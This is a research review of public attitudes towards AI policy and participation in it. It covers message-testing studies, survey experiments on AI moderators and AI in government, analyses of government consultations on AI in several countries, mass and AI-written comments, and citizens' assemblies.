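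"Tech-Positive Urbanites" are mostly mid-level office workers, often in technical jobs. They are highly educated, use AI a lot and protest much more often than the average citizen. They are also twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians" are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and they worry more about the world than about their own jobs. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group. The paper estimates that the two groups together include about 51 million people in the five countries.

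The researchers chose these groups partly because they are active. Their members are educated, well off and attentive to the news, and such people tend to take part in politics anyway. They may sign a petition about AI because they would sign petitions on many issues. To show that AI in particular would mobilise them, a survey would have to compare their willingness to act on AI with their willingness to act on another issue, such as housing.

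Trippenbach and colleagues found that women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. They suggest that people who feel the system works against them see AI as part of that system. Many respondents described technological change as something that happens to them. Campaigns that focus on the groups easiest to mobilise may get more signatures but leave out those who already feel they have the least say.

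### Everyday harms or catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than human extinction. They reason that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that affect their own lives. They point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of public warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news coverage of a teenager's death. They concede that search data are volatile and that nobody has tested the three psychological mechanisms on messages about AI.

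An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the message in each set that was most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, however, existential risk ranked fourth.

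Forcing people to choose helps because respondents who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly. But it only ranks the messages. Someone who would throw away all four leaflets still has to pick a best one, so the test can't show that the jobs messages would lead anyone to act or that the extinction messages would put anyone off.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health, so the ranking also doesn't divide neatly into everyday harms and catastrophes. The weapons and jobs messages may both describe harms that people can easily picture.

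Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly worded one could pull down the average. This happened with mental health, where the average rose to zero, the neutral point, when one message about an AI therapist was excluded. Wording may also have lowered the scores of the extinction messages. The study found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but it tested only a small set of messages.

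Their focus groups raise another doubt about the winning theme. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A compelling message can therefore lead people to sign up for a course instead of writing to their representative. Efficacy over AI policy would matter here, because people have to believe that a law could protect their jobs, and that they could help bring it about, before their worry becomes a reason to take part.

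Other polls give the argument mixed support. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that voters lean towards economic disruption when asked whether it or AI escaping human control worries them more. In the AP-NORC poll, where people rated each goal separately, similar shares called human control and protecting workers highly important. So people seem to put jobs first when they must choose, but concern about losing control is about as widespread. Since 73% of Americans now say they worry about human survival, it is hard to argue that most people refuse to think about it.

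The test supports only the conclusion that, in autumn 2025, Americans found messages about jobs and children more persuasive than three particular messages about extinction, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion. That finding is useful to a campaign choosing what to print on a leaflet, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail. The wider research on fear suggests that their effect would depend heavily on whether they also offered people something effective to do.

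Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that it might lead only to smaller changes. A campaign about children could end with an age limit on chatbots, after which many of the parents who supported it would have no reason to stay involved.

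## Experiments on AI, perceived control and willingness to take part

A poll can show that people who worry about AI also feel they have little control over it, but not whether one causes the other. Survey experiments address this by randomly assigning respondents to read different descriptions of the same situation. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the descriptions are probably the reason. Random assignment doesn't make a sample more representative, though, and respondents are still reacting to an imagined situation.

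### AI as moderator

In February 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 people in Germany how interested they would be in joining a political discussion that AI helped to run. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. In the experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, each person read about six tasks drawn at random from a list of twelve, which included selecting a balanced group of participants, checking facts and summarising contributions. Three descriptions assigned the task to AI and three to humans, in otherwise nearly identical words. After each description, people rated their interest in joining from 1 to 7.

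Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, and ratings of the discussion's quality were 0.29 points lower. The drop in interest was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, but it varied greatly between people. It was larger among those who saw more risk in AI, and smaller among those who saw more benefit or thought AI could develop human traits such as a sense of humour. By these estimates, someone one standard deviation more favourable to AI than average on all three measures would be 0.12 points more interested if AI did the task, while someone one standard deviation less favourable on all three would be 0.72 points less interested.

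The study concludes that AI creates a new divide in participation, separate from the one by education. Graduates were about as interested in joining as similar people without degrees. But the analysis did not test whether AI discouraged people without degrees more than graduates, so the new divide could still partly follow existing divides. For example, low earners in the British survey were less positive about AI, so AI moderators might discourage more of them.

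External efficacy did not predict interest either, once the analysis accounted for interest in politics and enjoyment of hard thinking, both of which did.

Many researchers consider summarising and organising arguments the most promising uses of AI in large discussions, but these were among the tasks respondents most wanted humans to do. They minded AI checking facts much less.

A later experiment suggests that AI doesn't always put people off taking part. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in each of two countries, the United States and Britain. Respondents imagined that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them, through either a human or a chatbot, about an issue they cared about. The chatbot made no detectable difference to their willingness to talk, and the estimates are precise enough to make a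 drop as large as Germany's unlikely. But respondents rated the chatbot more than half a point less acceptable on a 7-point scale and thought worse of the organisation using it.

The contrast may arise because talking to a campaign is different from joining a public discussion. The study designs may also contribute. Each German respondent read about both AI and human moderators, which encouraged them to compare the two, while each American or British respondent read about only one. A real invitation would also usually describe only one.

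People who have taken part in AI-moderated discussions seem fairly happy with them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which participants rated such discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, including whether the group considered opposing arguments. But these participants had already agreed to join, and a good experience can't change the minds of people who decline the invitation.

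### Efficient government and loss of control

AI can also affect how much control people feel they have when a government uses it to make decisions about them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* with 1,198 people in the UK, who were recruited and paid through the website Prolific. Each person read three descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions.

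One version described humans doing the work, and another described AI doing it faster and more consistently. The other three described the same benefits, but each added one structural risk: that the government could no longer manage without the AI, that people could hardly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could explain them. After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that control was slipping away, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

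| Description | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| AI, with dependence on it | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| AI, with decisions that are hard to challenge | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| AI, with decisions nobody can explain | −0.55 | +1.29 |

*The first row gives average scores, and the other rows give differences from it.*

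Describing the benefits of AI raised trust but lowered perceived control, while describing any of the risks lowered both. Describing the risks had large effects on perceived control. The share of people scoring above the midpoint for lost control was 45% when humans did the work and 82% when the government depended on AI.

Trust and perceived control can move in opposite directions for the same reason that Ruth, the retired engineer, can trust her energy regulator and still feel she has no influence on it. A faster tax office looks more competent but doesn't give anyone more say in its decisions.

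However, the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of efficiency. The experiment described human tax officials who were slow and sometimes made mistakes, and human welfare officials who took weeks to process an application. A description of quick, accurate human officials might have raised trust just as much. The results were also weaker for welfare, where the benefits of AI did not clearly reduce perceived control and two of the three risks did not clearly reduce trust, perhaps because the human system sounded so bad.

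The descriptions of risk were also strongly worded. In one, "an anonymous machine" made the most important tax decisions, and participants then answered a question about whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affected people's lives. The other risks had similar effects without this overlap, so the shared wording can't explain the whole result. Still, some people may have been reporting what they had just read about an imagined government, without changing their view of the real one.

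Even so, this measure is closer to external efficacy than Pew's question about control over AI in daily life, because it concerns decisions by government. It also offers some support for the idea that people could learn from automated decisions that government doesn't listen, as Joe Soss found they did from caseworkers. In a pretest with 301 people, the description of decisions that were hard to challenge lowered people's belief that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state, by 0.9 points. An easy appeal to a human official might therefore protect people's sense of control, but Wuttke and colleagues did not test this.

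### A survey that seems to disagree

In its ninth Global Dialogue, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which gathers public views on AI, found much more enthusiasm for AI in public decisions. The dialogue was a survey, not an experiment. CIP recruited 1,103 people in 69 countries through Prolific, and 67% of them were under 35.

In this survey, 77.2% said a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to take part. But 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything. At least a quarter of respondents must have given both answers (77.2 + 48.7 − 100 = 25.9). Either better information would lead some people who feel powerless to take part, or people readily say yes to a hypothetical offer that requires nothing of them.

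The difference between the two questions about willingness explains much of the apparent conflict with the German experiment. The German experiment compared AI with a human doing the same task, while CIP's respondents compared an AI report with no report. Suppose someone's interest in a local decision is 3.5 out of 7 without a report, 4.5 with a human-written report and 4.2 with an AI-written one. She would truthfully tell CIP that the AI report makes her more likely to take part, and she would still show the German experiment's 0.3-point penalty for AI.

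But CIP also asked people to choose between AI and human help with decisions about local services, and 46.7% preferred AI while 35.8% preferred humans. The wording of the 77.2% question can't explain this preference.

The AI's task also matters. The same respondents rejected AI that would act in their place: only 9.5% would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting for them, and 3.7% would most like an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. People seem to welcome AI most when it informs them, less when it moderates a discussion, and least when it speaks or decides for them.

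The distinction between informing and facilitating isn't clear-cut, though, since the Germans were wary of AI summaries, which also inform people. They may object to AI mediating between them and other participants. People can ignore an inaccurate private report, but an inaccurate summary of a discussion can change what everyone else thinks they said.

The sample probably explains some of the remaining difference, but age alone can't explain CIP's headline figure. Even if every respondent under 35 said a report would make them more likely to take part, about 31% of the older respondents must have said the same. In a population where a quarter of people are under 35, the total would then still be 48%. Recruiting through Prolific doesn't guarantee enthusiasm for AI, since the Americans and Britons who disliked chatbot campaigning came from the same site. CIP's mix of countries may matter more.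 To test this, researchers could offer people in several countries the same report, written by AI or by a human, or no report.

Some evidence suggests that AI can make people feel heard by informing them. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, had 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle use an AI tool that finds and summarises what people have said at city council meetings. The share who felt that local government hears their own voice rose from 28% to 46%, an increase of about 13 people. The study was small and had no control group, so some of the change may have come from participants answering the same question twice or wanting to please the researchers.

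If the effect is real, the tool made people feel better represented even though the council had done nothing new. The tool showed them what other residents had told the council, and discovering that others shared their concerns may explain the effect.

### What would make people join

No experiment appears to have tested how willingness to join policymaking on AI varies with payment, binding power, the topic, the sponsor or the way organisers describe the risks. Newer experiments are related but measure other outcomes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, where people generally preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and safety to innovation. The experiment measured which policies people prefer, but not whether they would help write them.

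In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), each participant tries three ways of contributing to a policy on an AI safety topic, in random order. In one, they join a discussion with AI agents that play people with other views. In another, an AI interviews them and then writes the policy alone. Participants then rate how satisfied they are and how fair each process was. The ratings could help organisers choose between formats, but they can't show what would attract people who would never sign up for such a study.

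A suitable design exists for mini-publics on other topics. In *Participating for what and how?*, Basile, Olmastroni and colleagues (2023) registered a plan for a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented options whose features vary at random. The experiment would run in five countries and vary eight features of a mini-public, including payment, topic, sponsor and whether its decisions would bind the government. Researchers could add AI to the plan's two topics, immigration and the environment, and vary whether the invitation stresses everyday harms or catastrophe.

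*Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* reports a conjoint experiment in three Swiss communities that hold democratic assemblies. People were more willing to attend when an assembly's design emphasised community. An invitation to "shape the future of AI" might therefore attract fewer people than one that offers a chance to spend time with neighbours.

Real invitations provide better evidence than hypothetical ones, but they are harder for researchers to vary. In January 2024, an Austrian heiress had 10,000 randomly chosen residents invited to a council that would give away 25 million euros of her money. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) describes the council as having almost no constraints on how to redistribute the money, which made it a rare mini-public with real power. But nobody was sent a matching invitation to a council without that power, so the case can't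 show how much the power affected people's willingness to take part.

The strongest test of an invitation also comes from Austria, where the government held nine one-day citizens' assemblies in 2023 on the lessons of the pandemic. For the draft paper *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) randomly varied the letter sent to 14,999 people. The standard letter asked for ideas and solutions. Another said that personal perspectives mattered, including those of people who are rarely heard, and it raised acceptances by about 17%. At that rate, if 5% of people accepted the standard letter, almost 6% would accept this one.

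The letter also changed who came. Assembly members scored higher than the general public on a measure of how far people think their own actions determine what happens to them, averaging 3.95 out of 5 compared with 3.50. The measure is broader than political efficacy, but the difference suggests that assemblies attract people who already feel in control. Members who came after the letter about personal perspectives scored 0.13 lower than those who came after the standard one, which narrowed the gap with the public.

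Bechtold and colleagues also report that the new letter put off less educated people. That result is doubtful, because their model seems to mix the letter's effect with the general tendency of less educated people to decline. Asking for perspectives instead of solutions seems well worth trying for an assembly on AI, where many people may think they know too little to contribute.

### The gap between saying and doing

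Most of these studies asked people what they would do, so saying yes did not commit them to any time or effort. In the calculus of participation, *C* is therefore close to zero. The German answers fit this. People with young children were about as interested in joining as others, and people in full-time work were slightly more interested, although both groups presumably have less free time. To accept a real invitation, they would have to find a babysitter or give up a day off.

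*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the gap. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models talked with people for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, for causes including nuclear disarmament, child poverty and opposition to facial recognition. People in the control groups discussed something unrelated, such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

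The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies to compare, the true correlation could still be moderate.

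Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase their support in the second experiment, but it was the least effective way to get them to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points. CIP's respondents may overestimate how much a report would do compared with that kind of help.

Another strategy was to give people evidence that individual actions have measurable results, which is close to telling them that they have influence. It worked, but no better than several other strategies, so the experiment gives little reason to think such evidence is especially good at getting people to act. The conversations also increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. That could matter for AI, since many people are already concerned about it.

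These experiments measured support for a petition, not whether people said they would sign one, so they can't show how often people who say they will take part actually do. Signing is also far easier than attending an assembly, and the participants were paid to have the conversation. The Austrian assemblies can't show how often people follow through either, because attendance was limited by seats as well as willingness. They had room for at most 360 of the 14,999 people invited, or 2.4%.

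There is therefore no reliable figure for how much to discount the 77.2% who told CIP they would be more likely to take part. Researchers could get one by asking a random sample whether they would join an assembly on AI, with the dates and payment specified, and then sending the same people a real invitation a few months later. If 40% said yes and 4% came, with a seat available for everyone, stated willingness would have overstated attendance tenfold. Varying the payment or the assembly's powers in both steps would also show whether the features people say matter to them affect whether they come.

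## Official consultations on AI: who answered and what governments did

Governments that want the public's views on AI policy usually hold a public consultation. Only 8% of people in the OECD survey had taken part in one on any subject in the past year. The largest of the six AI consultations in the table drew responses from about 1 in 3,000 adults.

| Consultation | Open for | Responses | From individuals | Share of adults |
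|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 9 weeks | 510 | 36% of those published | 0.0025% (1 in 40,000) |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 9 days | 73 | Not comparable | 0.0002% (1 in 500,000) |
| United States, open AI models, 2024 | 5 weeks | 326 | 74% | 0.0001% (1 in 800,000) |
| United Kingdom, copyright and AI, 2024–25 | 10 weeks | 11,520 | "a significant number" | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) |
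| United States, AI action plan, 2025 | 7 weeks | 10,068 | 93% | 0.004% (1 in 27,000) |
| Canada, AI strategy, 2025 | 1 month | Over 11,300 | 83% | 0.03% (1 in 3,000) |

*The shares use rough adult populations and count each response as one adult resident. Organisations and foreign companies also responded, so the true shares are lower.*

### From notice to reply

Officials open a consultation by publishing a notice, usually with a draft or discussion paper and a list of questions. People send comments before a deadline. Officials then sort and read the comments and publish a decision, ideally explaining what the comments changed.

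Most people never see the notice of a consultation, and those who do may not find the document or have time to answer. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) report in *Lost in Translation* that Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on social media five days before the deadline. Its announcements did not include the draft, which one respondent had trouble finding. The American consultation on open AI models had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. In Canada, the average respondent answered about 6 of the 26 questions.

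After people send comments, officials may also set aside short or duplicate ones, leave a point out of their summary, or consider a point and never reply to it.

A US agency making a binding rule must invite and consider public comments, and courts require it to address the significant ones (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026, *DOCKET*). These duties don't apply when an agency is gathering ideas for a report or a strategy, as in both American consultations in the table.

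### Australia, Colombia and the United States

Aaronson and Moreno compared three governments that had published the comments they received, choosing countries from different regions that they had not already compared. They excluded governments such as Canada's, which they say withheld comments for privacy reasons, so their three cases may be more open than average. For each country, they sorted respondents into groups, then looked for evidence that officials had publicised the consultation and used the answers.

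Individuals sent most of the American comments but only about a third of the Australian ones. Firms sent another 24% of the Australian comments, and research bodies, charities and trade associations sent most of the rest. In Colombia, 58% of respondents counted as academia and only one as an individual. But the form asked people which sector they worked in, so a lecturer giving her own opinion would probably have counted as academia.

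Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders. The evidence for this is thin because a third of the individuals were anonymous and some gave only a profession, such as "artist" or "systems engineer".

Australia did the most to reach people. Besides publishing a discussion paper, it held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and eleven roundtables with about 200 in total. During the consultation, an inquiry published its final report on Robodebt, a scheme that used automation to demand welfare repayments unlawfully. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to respond.

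The three governments also gave very different feedback:

- **Australia** published an interim response about five months after the consultation closed. It linked people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards. It also responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual.
- **Colombia** published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The roadmap credited citizens with improving it but kept the draft's structure and content, and did not point out any changes.
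- **The United States** published a report that mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced it. The official in charge had said in a speech that his agency "listened to concerns", without saying which.

### Were policymakers listening?

Aaronson and Moreno, whose paper's subtitle says policymakers "are not really listening", rated three governments on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide. All three informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but none earned the label "responsive".

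For Australia, that verdict is hard to reconcile with their own account of the expert group, which officials said they created partly because of the comments. The group was temporary and only advisory, so the change was small, but it gave people some of the expert oversight they had asked for.

The Colombian evidence is more damning but still incomplete. When Aaronson and Moreno asked the ministry what it had done with the comments, it replied that its technical team had analysed them and added the relevant ones to the final document. Six days is enough time to read 73 forms but very little to revise a national roadmap. Some respondents may also have agreed with the draft. Comparing each suggestion with the draft and the final text would help show whether the comments changed the roadmap.

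In the American case, there was no draft to compare with the final report. The report also doesn't mention the comments, so readers can't tell whether officials ignored them, used them without saying so, or read them and disagreed.

The documents support the narrower conclusion that all three governments could have done much more to reach people and that two did not show what the comments had changed. This still matters for political efficacy because people like Ruth, the retired engineer, can't feel that they have influence if they never hear about it.

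Explaining what a consultation changed need not take much work, at least when few people respond. A working group that advised California on the most advanced AI systems received just over 60 submissions on a draft. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarises the submissions and explains how the group used them in one section.

### The same complaint in Britain and America

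The UK and US governments each received more than 10,000 responses to a consultation on AI, within a few months of each other. In both countries, most responses came from people worried about AI companies using creative work without permission, but the two governments reacted very differently.

The UK asked about specific options for copyright and AI, and ministers preferred to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that only 3% of people who used the online survey supported this, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases and 7% wanted no change to the law.

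In March 2026, the UK government dropped its opt-out proposal. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the opt-out as "no longer the government's preferred way forward" and cites strong views in the consultation as one reason. Respondents therefore seem to have helped stop a policy they disliked, but ministers did not adopt the licensing option that respondents wanted. They decided to gather more evidence before changing the law.

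The comments were one of several sources of pressure on ministers. Copyright had become a major issue in Parliament while the consultation was open, and a new law required ministers to report on every option. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the opt-out because they thought other countries' rules were more permissive. The published record isn't enough to separate the effect of the comments from the effects of these other pressures.

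In the US, the White House asked a much broader question, about what a national AI plan should include. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, found that about 95% of individuals' comments concerned copyright. More than 90% were very short, negative and, in IFP's judgement, without substance. When the White House (2025) published the comments, it mentioned topics from chip manufacturing to scientific research, but not copyright.

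The final plan, published in July 2025, did not mention copyright either. *AI in every home*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compared the plan with 755 comments from organisations. The plan reflected common requests for AI education, data centres and cooperation between government and business, but left out two others, a national privacy law and safeguards on high-risk uses. The plan is advisory, though the president signed three binding orders the day it was published to carry out parts of it.

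Officials may have considered the copyright comments and rejected them. In a speech launching the plan, the president argued that enforcing copyright too strictly would hold back innovation. But the plan itself contained no answer to the thousands of people who had raised the issue.

Britain and America received similar numbers of responses, so the number of responses can't explain the different outcomes. British respondents had a specific proposal to oppose, and Parliament had required ministers to account for it. The two governments also had different priorities, so the design of the consultations may not be the main reason the outcomes differed.

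### Canada's strategy

Canada's innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked people how to speed up the safe adoption of AI, help Canadian AI companies grow, build computing infrastructure and increase public trust. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), respondents wanted more AI education and Canadian-controlled infrastructure, but many were sceptical of AI and urged caution.

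The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched the final strategy in June. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises free AI training for all Canadians, a new supercomputer, and better protection of privacy and children. It also sets a target of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

In his introduction, the minister writes that the strategy reflects what Canadians told the government. Its plans for education and infrastructure match what many of them asked for. But the government had already suggested these priorities in its questions, so it might have made the same promises without the consultation. People had more opportunity to influence how Canada adopts AI than whether it should try to adopt it quickly.

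### Mass and fake comments

Thousands of similar comments can come from real people or from someone inventing them. In a mass campaign, an organisation writes a template letter and asks its supporters to send it. Just under a third of the British responses used such templates. If a third of the online survey responses were templates that all favoured licensing, removing them would lower support for licensing only from 88% to 82%. The British result was lopsided mainly because people in the creative industries were much more likely to respond, so it is weak evidence of what the general public wanted.

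The best-known case of fake comments is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Spangher and colleagues put the number of comments at 25 million, many of them from mass campaigns. The FCC went ahead with the repeal. In 2021, New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, including millions sent in the names of real people without their consent. There were fake comments both for and against the rules.

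Only a tiny fraction of the comments got an answer. An earlier study traced about 1,200 links between individual comments and the FCC's replies. Spangher and colleagues used AI to find about nine times as many links, since agencies often answer a group of comments without citing any of them.

A template letter from a real person shows that she cares about the issue, but more copies give officials no new facts. A fake comment doesn't show that anyone cares, and it makes officials doubt the real ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Officials could then count form letters as a sign of public interest without treating each one as separate technical evidence, and flag near-identical comments that one organisation generated.

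### Comments written by AI

AI makes commenting much faster, which helps people who have something to say but little time to write. Suppose Ruth can now write her comment in 15 minutes instead of three hours. At 20 dollars an hour, that is 5 dollars' worth of her time instead of 60. If she still sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the rule, the change must be worth 50,000 dollars to her for commenting to be worthwhile, down from 600,000.

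But everyone else can write faster too. If twelve times as many people comment and officials give each comment a twelfth of the attention, Ruth's chance falls to 1 in 120,000, and the change must again be worth 600,000 dollars. She would be no more likely to comment than before, and the officials would have twelve times as much to read.

Officials may also learn less from AI-written comments. Spangher and colleagues compared several AI models' feedback on 558 sets of proposed US rules with what people had written. Only 18–30% of the models' points matched a point a person had made. About 5% of one model's points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's points, and that model hardly ever argued from personal experience.

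When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models agreed least often with labour unions and most often with government or industry. About three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Prompting models to write as a particular kind of commenter did not resolve these differences.

These models worked only from the proposal and, in some versions of the test, a few examples or facts. A nurse who tells a chatbot what happened on her ward should get a much more useful comment than one who just asks it to object to a rule. The newest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, is also more than a year old. Still, if many people submit a chatbot's first draft, officials could receive thousands of polite suggestions for small changes from people who oppose the whole rule.

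### Summaries written by AI

Governments also use AI to read the comments. At least seven US federal agencies do so. After its copyright consultation, however, the UK government promised that a person would read every response without using AI, and it assigned about 80 officials to the job.

Canada used four AI models to sort responses and find common themes, and people checked the results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) published its summary about three months after the consultation closed and estimates that AI saved months of work. ISED used some of the AI's text directly in the summary, according to *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit.

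The law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the summary hid disagreement among the government's 28 expert advisers. He says some wanted regulation quickly while others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian companies, but the summary presented trust in AI as a goal everyone shared. Geist also relied on AI summaries of the experts' reports, so his comparison has some of the same weaknesses. Officials may have softened the language themselves, as they often did before AI.

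The summary of public comments acknowledges that people were divided but mostly doesn't say how many held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* used keywords to estimate this and found that ethical harms mattered about as much to respondents as economic growth. Others can run similar checks because, according to Mondaq (2026), the government released both the submissions from its online portal and the experts' reports.

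*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI models by having them summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on two policy questions. Every model represented people who said they held a minority view less well than everyone else. This is a concern for consultations, where the only person to notice a technical flaw in a draft also holds a minority view. The test did not show whether human officials would do better, especially when tired and faced with 11,000 responses.

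### The case for consultations

A consultation can succeed with few responses because it is not a vote. If an official needs to know whether a draft rule would shut down a hospital's computers, one good comment from an engineer is enough.

The best evidence that comments matter comes from American rulemaking in general. Spangher and colleagues used AI to analyse 42.3 million comments on federal rules from 2016 to 2026. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They used the wording of about 11% of the comments that the analysis linked to revised parts of a rule, and 26% of those linked to added parts.

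These percentages leave out comments that had no detectable effect, and only about 18% of all comments could be linked to any response. Also, an agency may adopt a company's wording because the company's lobbyists suggested the same thing in a meeting.

Agencies also respond because judges can overturn a rule that the agency has not properly explained, which makes it risky to ignore a serious objection on the record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author argues that agencies cite comments partly to defend their rules in court. The legal duty is therefore more reliable at getting people an answer than at changing the rule.

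Tran and colleagues, who studied 40 US consultations on AI, also found evidence that these consultations bring in expertise from outside the industry. Among comments of the same length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Regulators who relied only on companies for information would have missed much of this material. But more citations don't necessarily mean better evidence or more influence, and businesses can also lobby officials directly.

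The study provides little information about ordinary people, however. It excluded 10,452 of the 13,698 comments because they were under two pages long, and individuals had sent about 80% of the excluded comments. Because its method looks for citations, it would also miss evidence such as an illustrator's one-paragraph account of how AI has affected her income.

This defence of consultations is strongest for technical rules that courts can review and weaker for a national strategy, where officials are freer to ignore objections and the main questions are about what people want. To find out what the public as a whole wants, a government would do better to survey a random sample or convene a group chosen by lottery.

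### What went with more or broader responses

The number of responses seems to depend heavily on whether an organised group thinks its income is at stake. The US received about 30 times as many comments on its AI action plan as it had on open AI models a year earlier, and most of the action plan comments were about copyright. Artists' organisations can tell their members that a consultation is open and what to write, which solves two of the problems that keep most people from responding.

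The time allowed has a less clear effect on the number of responses. Colombia allowed nine days and received the fewest, but Canada received far more in a month than Australia did in nine weeks. A deadline may have more effect on who responds. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and people with full workloads.

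A large response can also come from a narrow section of the public. Only 5% of the Canadian respondents who gave their age were 65 or older, compared with nearly a quarter of the adult population. Fewer than a third gave their age, so this figure is only a rough guide. In Australia, about as many people attended events as sent written comments. Events probably suit people who would rather talk than write, but Australia released no details of who attended.

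These six consultations differed in too many ways to show which features caused a larger or broader response. A government could find out by inviting randomly chosen residents to comment and randomly varying the invitation letter, as researchers did for Austria's 2023 assemblies on the pandemic. Some letters could include a one-page explanation of the proposal and others a promise of a personal reply. Officials could then compare who responded to each letter and how often they learned something new from the comments.

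## Citizens' assemblies and panels on technical questions other than AI

Officials who run a public consultation hear only from people who decide to write in. Choosing participants by lottery lets officials reach people who would never have written in, although most of those invited decline. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies and similar groups, reports in its *Assembling an Assembly Guide* that the OECD had counted 733 assemblies, panels and similar groups chosen by lottery by October 2023. Some of them dealt with questions about as technical as AI, such as whether to finish building a nuclear reactor.

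### From 20,000 letters to 40 seats

Organisers often choose members through two lotteries. First they draw addresses at random and send invitations. Then they draw the members from the volunteers, using stratified selection to match the group to the population on traits such as age and education. Chwalisz, writing for the OECD, reports that 59% of the processes it studied worked this way.

Suppose organisers write to 20,000 households and 4% respond with one volunteer each, which gives 800 volunteers for 40 seats. Graduates make up 35% of residents but 60% of volunteers, so a simple draw would give them about 24 seats. To match the population, the organisers draw 14 members from the 480 graduates and 26 from the 320 other volunteers. Each graduate then has a 2.9% chance of a seat, compared with 8.1% for each of the others.

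This only makes up for graduates' greater willingness to volunteer, so it isn't unfair to them. If one adult lives at each address, the organisers invited 7,000 graduates and 13,000 other people. Fourteen of the graduates and 26 of the others got seats, which is 1 in 500 for both groups.

Real volunteers are about this unrepresentative. Gill and Lord, in *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, analysed two recruitment drives by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs these lotteries. For an assembly on UK democracy, 20,000 letters produced 344 volunteers. Highly educated people were 2.2 times as common among them as in the population, and people with few or no qualifications were less than a third as common. For an assembly on the arts in Coventry, 15,000 letters produced 253 volunteers, with a similar skew.

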